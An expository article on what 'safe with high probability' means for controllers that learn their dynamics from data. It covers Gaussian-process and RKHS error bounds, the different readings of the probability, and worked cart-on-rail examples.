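# High-probability safety guarantees for controllers that learn their model from data

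## What does a learning-based controller promise when it is called safe with high probability?

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering in which a computer steers a machine, such as a drone, a racing car or a robot arm, using a model built at least partly from measurements of that machine. Many papers in the field prove a theorem of roughly this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays within its limits at all times, where δ is a small number the designer picks, such as 0.05.

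Control engineers describe a machine by its state, the list of numbers that determines how it will respond next. For a drone, these are its position, speed and tilt. The input is what the controller chooses at each moment, such as the thrust of the motors. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. A controller is a rule that picks the input from the present state. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which the controller picks the input from everything measured so far. A safety constraint is a condition on the state or the input that must hold at every time step. For example, the drone must not touch the wall, and its motors must not draw more current than they can withstand.

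Physics supplies a good part of the dynamics, but rarely all of it. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm. Its engineers may know the moments of inertia and centres of mass only roughly, the arm bumps into things that the equations leave out, and mechanical stress changes it over the years. Engineers could model the friction in each joint, the drag on a drone or the weight of a parcel by hand, but they would have to repeat the work for each new machine or parcel. The usual practice is therefore to keep the physics model and learn only its error. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) writes the dynamics as a sum h + g, where h comes from first principles and g is the unknown error of h. In the paper's simulated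 experiment, a weak motor has to balance a pendulum, and h contains too small a mass and no friction. A controller designed on h alone applies too little torque and can balance the pendulum only from a small range of starting positions.

### A cart on a rail

One small system is enough to show how the guarantees work:

x⁺ = x + u + g(x) + w

In a simple example, a cart on a rail has position x now and x⁺ one step later. The controller chooses a push u of any size. An unknown function g gives an extra push that depends on where the cart is, perhaps because the rail sags. The noise w takes a new value at every step, averages zero and never exceeds 0.01 in size. The safety constraint is that x must stay in [−1, 1].

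If g were known, the push u = −x − g(x) would bring the cart to within 0.01 of the centre in one step. Since g is unknown, the controller has to learn it. Each step provides a noisy measurement of g(x), because x⁺ − x − u = g(x) + w. For example, if the cart is at 0.5, the controller applies u = −0.2, and the cart moves to 0.37, then g(0.5) + w = 0.07. Since |w| ≤ 0.01, g(0.5) lies between 0.06 and 0.08.

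Nothing about g(0.6) follows from this. *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004) points out that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of measurements, so without some assumption about the function and the noise, the data put no limit on the error of an estimate. This matters for safety because the controller has to predict what will happen at places the cart has not yet visited. Every guarantee in the field therefore assumes that g is smooth in some sense.

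### Two ways to say that a function is smooth

The simpler assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for all x and x′

With L = 1, the measurement at 0.5 now does say something about 0.6. Over a distance of 0.1 the function can move by at most 0.1, so g(0.6) lies between −0.04 and 0.18. At −0.5, a full unit away, the same reasoning leaves the range from −0.94 to 1.08, which is nearly worthless. With several measurements one computes such a range from each and keeps the overlap. (Where L comes from is a separate and harder matter.)

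The other assumption takes longer to explain, and most of the theorems use it. It begins with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the values of g at two inputs are related. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

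A Gaussian process, or GP, turns a kernel into predictions. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that the kernel supplies. Given measurements, the distribution narrows, and at every input x it yields a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). For a single measurement y at x₁, with a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance and an assumed noise variance s², the formulas are short:

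μ(x) = k(x, x₁)·y / (1 + s²) and σ(x)² = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + s²)

With more data, the numbers become vectors and matrices, but the idea is the same. The cart's one measurement is y = 0.07 at 0.5, with ℓ = 0.5 and s = 0.01. At 0.5, σ is 0.01, about the size of the noise. At 0.6, the prediction is 0.069 and σ rises to 0.20. At −0.5, the prediction falls to 0.009 and σ is 0.99, almost the same as its value of 1 before any data.

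The same kernel also generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. The members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel, centred at different points: f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + …, with weights that die away fast enough if the sum has no end. Each member has an RKHS norm, which measures its size and roughness together:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The smoothness assumption is that g belongs to this space and that ‖g‖ ≤ B for some B that the designer knows. This bound limits how steep g can be as well as how large. For the squared exponential kernel, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖√(2 − 2k(x, x′)). With ℓ = 0.5, a function that rises by 0.3 between two points 0.1 apart must therefore have a norm of at least 1.5, while a function that rises by 0.3 over a distance of 1 can have a norm of 0.23.

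The GP and the RKHS are easy to confuse because both are built from the same kernel. In the theorems that assume a norm bound, g is one fixed function in the RKHS, and the GP is used only to compute μ and σ. Assuming only a Lipschitz constant L would be much simpler, but Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, argue that Lipschitz continuity alone is often too coarse. Learning guarantees built on it degrade rapidly as the number of input dimensions grows, while a kernel can express finer grades of smoothness. Many papers assume both a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant, though for the usual kernels a norm bound already implies some Lipschitz constant.

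The noise needs an assumption as well. The standard one is that it is sub-Gaussian with scale R, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. For noise with mean zero, the condition is

E[exp(t·w)] ≤ exp(t²R²/2) for every real number t

where E denotes the average over the noise. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size always qualifies, so the cart's w is sub-Gaussian with R = 0.01.

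### Where the pieces came from

These ideas came from different fields over about thirteen years. Milanese and Novara worked in system identification, the part of control engineering that builds models from data. They assumed limits on the noise and on the gradient of the unknown function, and derived guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the function without using probability. Their test cases included a water heater and a car suspension. Srinivas and colleagues, whose conference paper appeared in 2010, studied bandit problems, in which an algorithm looks for the best option by trying options one at a time. They used a GP to bound the unknown payoff with high probability, but their algorithm could try very bad options during the search. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presented SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from options known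 to be safe and tries a new one only if the error bound implies that its payoff will be above a set threshold. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Stenger and colleagues credit a 2016 paper on tuning controllers with bringing this safe form of trial and error into control and robotics. In SafeOpt, one trial does not affect the next, but a push on a cart changes where the cart is for the next push. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to a system's dynamics, so that the machine could collect data while a learned model kept it inside a region from which it could recover.

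### The usual theorem in four parts

Most safety theorems in this literature fit one template. For the cart it looks like this.

1. The assumptions: g has RKHS norm at most B for a stated kernel, w averages zero and never exceeds 0.01 in size, and the cart starts somewhere that a known backup controller can keep safe.
2. The data: a list of positions and pushes, each with the position that followed, from which the designer computes μ and σ.
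3. The event: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true g satisfies |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) at every x in [−1, 1] at once, and goes on doing so as more data arrive. The scaling factor β is a number that grows with B and as δ shrinks.
4. The conclusion: if the event holds, the controller keeps x in [−1, 1] at all times.

Only the third part involves probability. If the event holds, the conclusion follows with certainty, because the designer builds the controller to be safe for every function inside the band μ ± βσ, and the true g is one of those functions. This is also why the conclusion can cover all times. The theorem allows a probability of at most δ that the band misses g, and this single δ applies to the whole run. If it allowed a fresh chance δ of failure at each step, failure would become nearly certain over a long enough run.

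Little would work without the backup controller in the first part. If β were 2, the band at −0.5 would be almost 4 wide after the cart's single measurement, about twice the length of the permitted interval, so no push from there could be certified safe. The cart has to start in a region where the backup controller is already known to keep it safe, then use data to expand that region. SafeOpt needs an initial set of safe options for the same reason.

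### The template in a published theorem

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues prove a rather strong high-probability safety guarantee in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025). They test it on simulated car racing and on a drone that must avoid obstacles and fly through a gate. Their system is x(k+1) = f*(x(k), u(k)) + η(k), where f* is the whole unknown dynamics and η is the noise.

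The guarantee has all four parts. The paper assumes that each component of f* has an RKHS norm below a known bound, that the dynamics are Lipschitz, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian and always stays in a known set W. It also assumes that the machine starts in a safe set with a controller that can keep it there, and it adds a technical condition on how fast the model can learn. The data come from a single continuous run, whereas earlier methods often had to return the machine to its starting point between trials, which is awkward for a drone in mid-air. The event is that, after every model update n, f* lies in the set Fₙ of all functions that fit inside the error bounds computed so far. This event has probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 1 concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state and the input satisfy their constraints at every time step k, and exploration ends after a finite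 number of rounds with the model accurate enough to plan nearly every manoeuvre that safe exploration can reach.

The algorithm plans a stretch of motion in advance. It accepts a plan only if the machine would satisfy every constraint and finish back in the safe set for all functions f in Fₙ and all noise values in W. Among the acceptable plans, it looks for one that might take the machine where the model's predictions are still uncertain. The machine carries out the plan, and the new measurements shrink Fₙ, so the algorithm can then accept plans it would have rejected before. If f* is in Fₙ, the algorithm has checked the plan against it, so the machine is safe.

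### Ignorance and noise

That acceptance test contains two "for all"s, one over the set Fₙ and one over the set W. Fₙ represents uncertainty about the dynamics, which more data can reduce, while W represents future noise and stays the same size however long the machine runs.

Suppose the controller aims the cart at a target position r with the push u = r − x − μ(x). The cart then lands at r + (g(x) − μ(x)) + w. If the model's error bound is e everywhere, the cart ends up within e + 0.01 of the target, so the controller can safely aim no closer to the end of the rail than 1 − e − 0.01. With e = 0.2, the furthest safe target is 0.79. Reducing e to 0.02 moves it to 0.97. Even with perfect knowledge of g, it would be 0.99, because w can still move the cart by 0.01.

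Model error and noise also behave differently over time. If μ(0.5) is wrong by 0.03, it stays wrong by 0.03 on every visit until the model changes, so repeated visits can expose the error. Noise affects both the measurements and the cart's motion. Averaging over many measurements helps with the first effect, but no amount of past data makes it possible to predict which way noise will push the cart at the next step.

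So a promise about all times needs a hard limit on the noise, and being sub-Gaussian is not enough. If w were Gaussian, very large values would be rare but possible at every step, and over an endless run one of them would eventually push the cart past the end of the rail, even with a perfect model and the best possible controller. For noise without a limit, Scampicchio and colleagues describe the alternative of chance constraints, which must hold only with a stated probability. They also note that assuming a limit can be restrictive, and that planning for the worst case can make a controller overly cautious. Prajapat and colleagues do assume a limit. Their method is guaranteed to explore down to a safety margin that can be as small as the user likes if there is no noise, but otherwise has a minimum proportional to the largest noise value.

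## What is the probability a probability of?

A probability refers to something that could have turned out differently. When a controller learns from data, that could be the measurement noise, the runs that happened to go into a test, the next run, or even the unknown function g, if one treats it as random. Researchers use the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" for all of these. The four common readings are frequentist, Bayesian, two-layer and marginal. Each gives a 99% guarantee a different meaning for the person standing next to the machine.

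### A fixed function and random noise

In the frequentist reading, g is one particular function. It is a property of the rail, and it would be the same if the engineers repeated the whole experiment tomorrow. The noise would differ, and with it the measurements, the prediction μ and the band around μ. In full, the claim is:

for every g with ‖g‖ ≤ B: P( |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x, after every update ) ≥ 1 − δ

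*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), a study of SafeOpt and its descendants, stresses that this probability is over the process that generates the data, with the target function fixed. If 1,000 engineers each ran the learning experiment on the same rail, with fresh noise, and computed a band, then on average at most 1,000·δ of the bands would fail to contain g, provided the assumptions hold. Any particular band either contains g or doesn't, and the theorem doesn't give a probability that it does.

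Suppose a procedure ignores the data and rolls a hundred-sided die. If it rolls a 1, it outputs an empty band. Otherwise, it outputs an infinitely wide one. Its coverage is 99% for every g, yet anyone who looks at the output knows for certain whether the band contains g. Nobody would use this procedure, but it shows that a frequentist confidence level describes how a method performs over repetitions, which can differ from what one should believe about the result in hand.

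### A random function and fixed data

A Bayesian starts from a probability distribution over functions, the prior, which expresses what the designer believes before measuring anything. Here the prior is the GP itself. Now g is random, and the data, once they are in, are just numbers:

if g ~ GP(0, k): P( |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

The vertical bar means "given". σ(x) is literally a standard deviation only under this reading. Scampicchio and colleagues describe how to obtain a "credible region" of any chosen probability from the posterior, which is the distribution over functions given the data. The engineer wants to know how likely g is to lie in a region given these measurements, and a credible region gives that probability. But the probability is only as good as the prior. It is correct on average over many rails drawn from the prior, but it can be badly wrong for a single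 rail.

The cart's one measurement shows this. With y = 0.07 at 0.5, the GP predicts 0.069 at 0.6 with σ = 0.20, so the interval of two standard deviations runs from −0.33 to 0.47. Under the prior, g(0.6) lies in that interval with a probability of about 95%. But suppose the rail has g(0.5) = 0.07 and g(0.6) = 0.50. The noise never exceeds 0.01, so the measurement must be between 0.06 and 0.08, which puts the top of the interval between 0.455 and 0.475. The 95% interval therefore always misses 0.50, and its frequentist coverage for this rail is zero.

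The rail is not especially rough. The smallest RKHS norm of any function through those two points is about 2.2, so a designer who assumes B = 3 has to allow for such a function. In a frequentist theorem, β must be large enough to cover every function in the class, including the hardest one, while a Bayesian interval can miss some functions as long as they are improbable under the prior.

With a lot of data, the disagreement can shrink. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, fixed a true function and asked how often Bayesian intervals contain it. Earlier work on a simpler model had found that coverage could fall far below the stated level or rise to 100%, depending on how well the prior's smoothness matched the truth. In their own setting, with a single input spread evenly over its range, a 95% interval covers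 the truth 97.6% or 96.9% of the time in the large-data limit for two choices of prior smoothness, provided the prior is no smoother than the truth.

That is encouraging for GP regression in general, but a controller rarely works under those conditions. Yang and colleagues draw the inputs independently at random, whereas a cart collects its data along a path determined by its own controller. The squared exponential kernel also models functions as infinitely differentiable, which is a strong assumption for a rail.

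### The prior rules out the functions that the theorem covers

Averaging over functions drawn from the GP does not turn a frequentist theorem that assumes a norm below some B into a Bayesian guarantee, because the theorem covers almost none of those functions. Averaging would work if nearly every draw had a norm below B, since the theorem would then cover nearly all of them.

A function drawn from a GP belongs to a given RKHS with probability either zero or one. This is Driscoll's zero-one law of 1973, which *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) presents in a generalised form. The probability is zero for the RKHS of the GP's own kernel whenever that space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential kernel on an interval. According to *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel* (2024), this RKHS contains the functions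 that the GP produces "in basically no situation of interest".

The reason is fairly easy to see. One can write a draw from the GP as a sum

F = Z₁e₁ + Z₂e₂ + Z₃e₃ + …

where the eᵢ are fixed functions that each have norm 1 and are perpendicular to each other in the RKHS, and the Zᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. By Pythagoras, the squared norm of the first m terms is Z₁² + … + Zₘ², which is m on average. It grows without limit as one adds terms. A function inside the RKHS needs coefficients that die away, and the Zᵢ never do. (The 2025 text warns that this is a heuristic and that the real proof takes another route.)

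For the squared exponential kernel, these draws are infinitely differentiable and lie in spaces only slightly larger than the RKHS. But their RKHS norm is infinite, so no B is large enough to bound it. A designer who treats the GP as a real belief and also assumes ‖g‖ ≤ B is therefore assuming something that has probability zero under that belief.

Using two kernels partly solves this problem. For Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness, a draw from one kernel does belong to the RKHS of a rougher one if their smoothness parameters differ by more than half the number of input dimensions. Even then the norm varies from draw to draw, so the designer still has to find a value for B.

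The two readings get mixed up even in careful work. Scampicchio and colleagues write uniform error bounds from the theory of bandit problems as probabilities under the posterior. The scaling factor in these bounds typically depends on quantities such as the largest RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues state bounds of this type with the function fixed and the noise random. The notation differs only in a subscript on P, but under the posterior the RKHS norm of g is infinite with probability one, so a scaling factor computed from it would be infinite too. Scampicchio and colleagues cite the zero-one law behind this result in a box on kernel methods in the same review.

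### One input and all inputs

An important difference between the two formulas above is that the frequentist claim has "for all x" inside the probability, while the Bayesian claim, as written, applies to one x at a time.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-Based Safety-Stability-Driven Control for Safety-Critical Systems under Model Uncertainties*, designed a cruise controller for a car driving in a line of human-driven cars. A GP learns the error of the physics model, and the controller looks for inputs that are safe for every error between μ − cσ and μ + cσ. The paper gives the confidence as 95.5% for c = 2 and 99.7% for c = 3. It then proves a lemma that a car starting in the safe set stays there with probability at least 1 − δ. The first step of the proof is that, with this probability, the error lies inside the interval for all states.

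95.5% is the probability that a single Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean. Under the posterior, it applies to one state at a time, but the lemma needs a probability that covers all states at once. The paper also assumes that the error has a bounded RKHS norm, which makes the error a fixed function, so the 95.5% is not a probability over the noise either.

A bound that is likely to hold at any one state can be much less likely to hold at all of them. Take 20 states with no data nearby, far enough apart that the values of g there are practically independent. The chance that all 20 values lie within two standard deviations of the mean is 0.9545²⁰, or 39%. With three standard deviations it is 95%, but real state spaces can contain many more than 20 such states. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six state variables, which are two for position, one for tilt,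 and the speed of each. Three well-separated values for each variable give 729 combinations, and the chance that g stays within three standard deviations at all of them is 14%.

Nearby inputs do not add to this count in the same way, because the kernel correlates their values. This makes a uniform bound over infinitely many inputs possible. In many cases the bound needs a scaling factor larger than 2 or 3, and that factor has to come from a proof about the whole function.

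Zheng and colleagues also remark that, as more data come in and σ shrinks, the probability of staying safe will usually be much higher than 1 − δ. But a smaller σ only narrows the band, which lets the controller do more, without making the band more likely to contain the true function.

### Fresh runs

The claims so far concern the model. An engineer can also skip the model and ask about the outcome: if this controller, exactly as it is now, makes another run, how likely is it to break the constraint? Call that number V, the violation probability. The engineer cannot observe V directly and has to estimate it from a sample of runs, which may be unrepresentative. The two-layer reading keeps these two uncertainties apart:

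P( V ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, where V = P( a fresh run breaks the constraint )

The outer probability is over the sample of runs, and the inner one is over the fresh run. Learning theorists call such a statement PAC, for "probably approximately correct". δ measures the "probably" and ε the "approximately". With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the engineer has 99% confidence that at most one run in 20 will fail. The statement applies only if the fresh run comes from the same distribution of starting positions and disturbances as the sample.

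A two-layer guarantee is much weaker than the frequentist guarantee for the cart. Under the frequentist guarantee, no run ever fails if the good event happens, whereas a two-layer guarantee allows some runs to fail even when its good event happens.

The marginal reading combines both uncertainties into one number α:

P( a fresh run breaks the constraint ) ≤ α, over the sample and the fresh run together

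Conformal prediction uses a set of calibration runs to draw a region around its predictions. Its standard guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all possible samples. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) contrasts this average with the coverage obtained from the sample actually drawn, which can be lower. For the common split version of the method, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of this actual coverage, which is a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the actual coverage is 90% on average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets lead to coverage below 85%. An engineer cannot tell from the marginal guarantee whether their calibration set is one of these.

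Each guarantee implies a weaker form of the other. A two-layer guarantee implies a marginal one with α = ε + δ. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, a marginal guarantee implies that V exceeds ε with probability at most α/ε, so α = 0.01 still allows up to a 10% chance that more than a tenth of all runs fail. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) applies the same inequality to another weakness of averages, that coverage can be poor for particular inputs. If 1% of the cart's runs start close to the end of the rail, a controller that fails on all of those runs and no others has an overall violation probability of just 1%.

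### The objection to two layers

In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) defend two-layer guarantees but concede that it is reasonable to object to them, because two nested probabilities are hard to interpret and conventional control theory offers complete certainty as long as the model is accurate. If an operator hears "99% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail", neither number is the chance that the next run fails. In their survey of the field, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) worry more about the inner layer. However small ε is, it allows rare violations, and a rare violation may be fatal.

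The reply of Dietrich and colleagues is that certainty costs too much. Suppose a function h says by how much a run breaks the constraint, depending on where it starts in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and tests have shown that h is positive on at most a fraction ε of the ball. To conclude anything about the worst case, one needs some limit on how fast h can change, such as a Lipschitz constant L. Even then, h could have a narrow peak that the tests missed, with a height of

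L·ε^(1/d)

For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 in two dimensions but 0.46 in six. Getting the worst case below γ takes on the order of (L/γ)^d samples, or about a million for γ = 0.1 in six dimensions. An engineer with a Lipschitz constant and that many samples could place them on a grid and remove both layers of probability, so there is little point in removing only one.

This argument is convincing for a designer who knows nothing about the system except a Lipschitz constant, but it applies less to systems with more structure. Samari and colleagues describe how, for a linear system without noise, data from a single sufficiently varied run can support a guarantee that involves no probability. The difficulty of obtaining certainty also doesn't make two numbers any easier to explain to an operator. In practice, it helps more that δ, the outer probability, can be made very small with few extra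 runs, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Dietrich and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁹ in their experiments, which is small enough to more or less ignore, so the operator only has to decide whether ε is acceptable.

### One step and a whole run

A failure probability must also specify the period it covers. A chance constraint might limit the probability that the cart leaves [−1, 1] to at most 1% at each step. If the steps were independent, the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps could be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

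Independence is an assumption, and without it, a 1% risk at each of 100 steps can mean a risk of anywhere from 1% to 100% for the whole run. The risk is 1% if all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs, and 100% if every run fails exactly once, at a step equally likely to be any of the 100.

The usual fix is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each of the 100 steps has a risk of δ/100, the whole run has a risk of at most δ, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. For a Gaussian error, a two-sided risk of 1% corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations and a risk of 0.01% to 3.89, so dividing the risk by 100 widens the margin by only about half.

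Unequal shares can cover an endless run. If step k gets the share 6δ/(π²k²), the shares add up to exactly δ. The margin then has to keep growing, though slowly, which is acceptable for an error bound but can't continue forever on a rail of fixed length.

Tests on fresh runs can avoid the problem by counting whole runs. Dietrich and colleagues do this for a simulated linear system with two state variables. They used 1,500 runs to build a tube that should contain the system's whole path, then tested it on 1,500 new runs, counting a run as a violation if it left the tube at any instant. There were 138 violations. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that at most 14.4% of fresh runs ever leave the tube. A per-step risk would have been much lower, but an operator needs the risk for the whole run.

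### Errors that last

The frequentist template needs no such division into steps. The drawback of its single δ is that a band that misses g may keep missing it in the same place.

Suppose the model predicts that g(0.8) is 0 and bounds it between −0.05 and 0.05, but the true value is 0.3. From 0.8, the controller treats any target up to 0.94 as safe. It aims for 0.9, and the cart lands near 1.2, well past the end of the rail. If somebody puts the cart back at 0.8 without changing the model, the same thing happens again. A δ of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of having a controller that makes this error every time it attempts the move, rather than one accident in every 100 moves.

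New data may reveal an error without correcting it. The measurement after the first crash lies far outside the band, so an engineer who looks at it will know that something is wrong. But in the method of Prajapat and colleagues, for instance, the set of candidate functions can only shrink, so once it excludes the true dynamics, no later measurement can restore them. Not every miss leads to an accident, however, because the band may be wrong on a part of the rail where the cart never goes, or too pessimistic on a part where it does.

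The difference between a lasting error and a passing one matters in practice when a company owns many machines. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the error bound actually fails with exactly that probability. If 1,000 machines each learn from their own data, with independent noise, about 10 of them end up with an invalid model. The number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of there being none is about 1 in 23,000, so the company can expect a few machines with invalid models and can look for them.

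If the company instead trains one model and copies it to 1,000 identical machines, the average number of invalid models is still 10, but there is now a 99% chance that no machine has an invalid model and a 1% chance that all 1,000 have the same one. If the machines differ slightly in wear or load, each has its own g, and the theorem covers only the machine that supplied the data.

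## How do measurements become an error bound on the dynamics?

If β is large enough, the frequentist theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) at every x and after every new measurement. The regression supplies μ and σ, so only β remains to be found. The data are one-step prediction errors. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, obtain them by comparing the state the machine reached with the state the physics model predicted. For the cart, these errors are x⁺ − x − u.

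Suppose we have two measurements from the cart, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The kernel is squared exponential with length scale 1, the noise never exceeds R = 0.01, and the designer assumes a norm bound of B = 1. We want to know how far the prediction at x = 0 can be from g(0).

### Splitting the error

A GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements:

μ(x) = h₁y₁ + … + hₙyₙ, where h = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

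Here K is the matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between the measured inputs, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ, written s² in the one-measurement formulas earlier, is the noise variance that the designer enters into the regression. It doesn't have to match the real noise. In the example λ is 0.01, and both weights at x = 0 are then 0.546.

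Each measurement is g(xᵢ) + wᵢ, so the error splits in two:

g(x) − μ(x) = [ g(x) − Σᵢ hᵢg(xᵢ) ] − Σᵢ hᵢwᵢ

The bracket is the smoothness error, which would be there even if the noise were zero. The last sum is the noise error.

The norm bound takes care of the smoothness error. An RKHS has an inner product, and the inner product of g with the kernel function centred at x is simply g(x). The smoothness error is therefore the inner product of g with

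k(x, ·) − Σᵢ hᵢk(xᵢ, ·)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The norm of g is at most B, and the squared norm of the other function is σ(x)² − λ(h₁² + … + hₙ²), which is at most σ(x)². So the smoothness error is at most Bσ(x).

A standard deviation appears in a theorem about a fixed function because, apart from the small correction with λ, σ(x) is the largest error the weighted sum can make at x for a function of norm 1. In the example, σ(0) = 0.191, and the sharper version with the correction gives 0.175.

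### Betting on the noise

The noise error in this example is at most 0.011, because each of the two noise values is at most 0.01 and has a weight of 0.546. But the theorem also has to hold for noise without a hard limit, for every x at once, for any number of measurements, and for inputs that depend on earlier data.

The dependence on earlier data can bias an average even when the noise has no bias. Suppose the noise w is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. An algorithm measures g(0.5) once and stops if the result is above g(0.5). Otherwise it measures again and averages the two results. The final error is +0.01 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and −0.01 with probability 1/4, so the average error is +0.0025. No choice of controller avoids this kind of dependence, because the cart's next position includes the last noise value.

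Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, handle all of this with what amounts to a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on the noise. She picks a function f beforehand. At step i she sees the input xᵢ, and then the noise wᵢ arrives and multiplies her wealth by

exp( f(xᵢ)wᵢ/R − f(xᵢ)²/2 )

The sub-Gaussian assumption, with t = f(xᵢ)/R, implies that this factor is at most 1 on average. This is true however the controller picked xᵢ, as long as the assumption holds given everything that has happened so far. Her wealth is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average.

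The chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If she quit as soon as it did, her average wealth would be at least 1/δ times the probability of getting there, and it can't exceed the one coin she started with. Because this limits the chance of reaching 1/δ at any time, the bound holds for all sample sizes without splitting δ among them.

A single f limits only one combination of the noise values, so the gambler spreads her coin over all functions at once, in proportions given by a GP with kernel k/λ. Her total wealth after n steps has a closed form:

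wealth = det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( N²/2R² ), where N² = wᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹w

With probability at least 1 − δ this never reaches 1/δ, which means that at every n

N² ≤ R²·( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ )

A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that the noise error at x is at most N·σ(x)/√λ. N does not depend on x, so one random number controls the noise error at every input simultaneously. Adding the smoothness error gives the bound:

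|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), with β = B + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ )

Chowdhury and Gopalan sketch these steps for λ = 1, and the full proof needs more care when K is not invertible. The GP in the argument only determines how the gambler divides her coin, so the proof does not assume that g was drawn from it.

### What the bound costs

For the cart's two measurements, ln det(I + K/λ) is 8.78 and −2 ln δ is 9.21 when δ = 0.01. The square root of their sum is 4.24 and R/√λ is 0.1, so β = 1 + 0.1 × 4.24 = 1.42. Multiplying β by σ(0) = 0.191 gives a half-width of 0.272.

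Lowering δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ raises the half-width to 0.326. Going back to δ = 0.01 and doubling B raises it to 0.463. So a failure probability ten million times smaller costs 20%, while a factor of two in the norm bound costs 70%. A designer might as well make δ tiny and do all their worrying about B. (Whether anyone can know B is a question for later.)

Raising the confidence level widens the bound only slightly, which also helps with machines that have several state variables. The designer can fit a separate GP to each component of the dynamics and give each one an equal share of δ. With six components, the half-width in the example increases from 0.272 to 0.280.

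More data raises β and lowers σ. A new measurement at x adds ln(1 + σ(x)²/λ) to the log determinant, where σ(x) is the value before the measurement, so β rises noticeably only when the machine measures somewhere unfamiliar. If the cart takes a third measurement at 0, β rises from 1.42 to 1.44, σ(0) falls from 0.191 to 0.089, and the half-width falls to 0.128.

The choice of λ has a large effect on the half-width. For these two inputs, 0.01 is close to the best value. With λ = 1 the half-width is 0.655. With λ = R² = 0.0001, a natural choice because it is the largest variance the noise can have, R/√λ is 1, β is 6.2 and the half-width is 1.09. This is worse than the bound of 1 that holds without any data, since a function of norm 1 never exceeds 1 in size. The designer has to choose λ before seeing the measurements, because the theorem covers only one λ at a time.

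### The bounds from 2010 to 2021

The first bound of this form came from Srinivas and colleagues. As Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it, the scaling factor at step t is

√( 2B² + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ) )

where γ is the maximum information gain, the largest value that ½ ln det(I + K/λ) could have taken for any choice of t − 1 inputs. The noise has to be bounded by R, and λ has to be R². For the cart on [−1, 1] after two measurements, β comes to about 716 and the half-width to 125. That is valid, but not much help with a function that stays between −1 and 1. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (a 2017 paper on the same kind of bound) calls it "quite loose".

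Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with

β = B + R·√( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

This removes the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm, and allows any sub-Gaussian noise. For the cart, β is only 1.04. But the theorem needs λ to be at least 1, and such a large λ makes the regression give less weight to the data. σ(0) rises to 0.634, so the half-width is 0.657.

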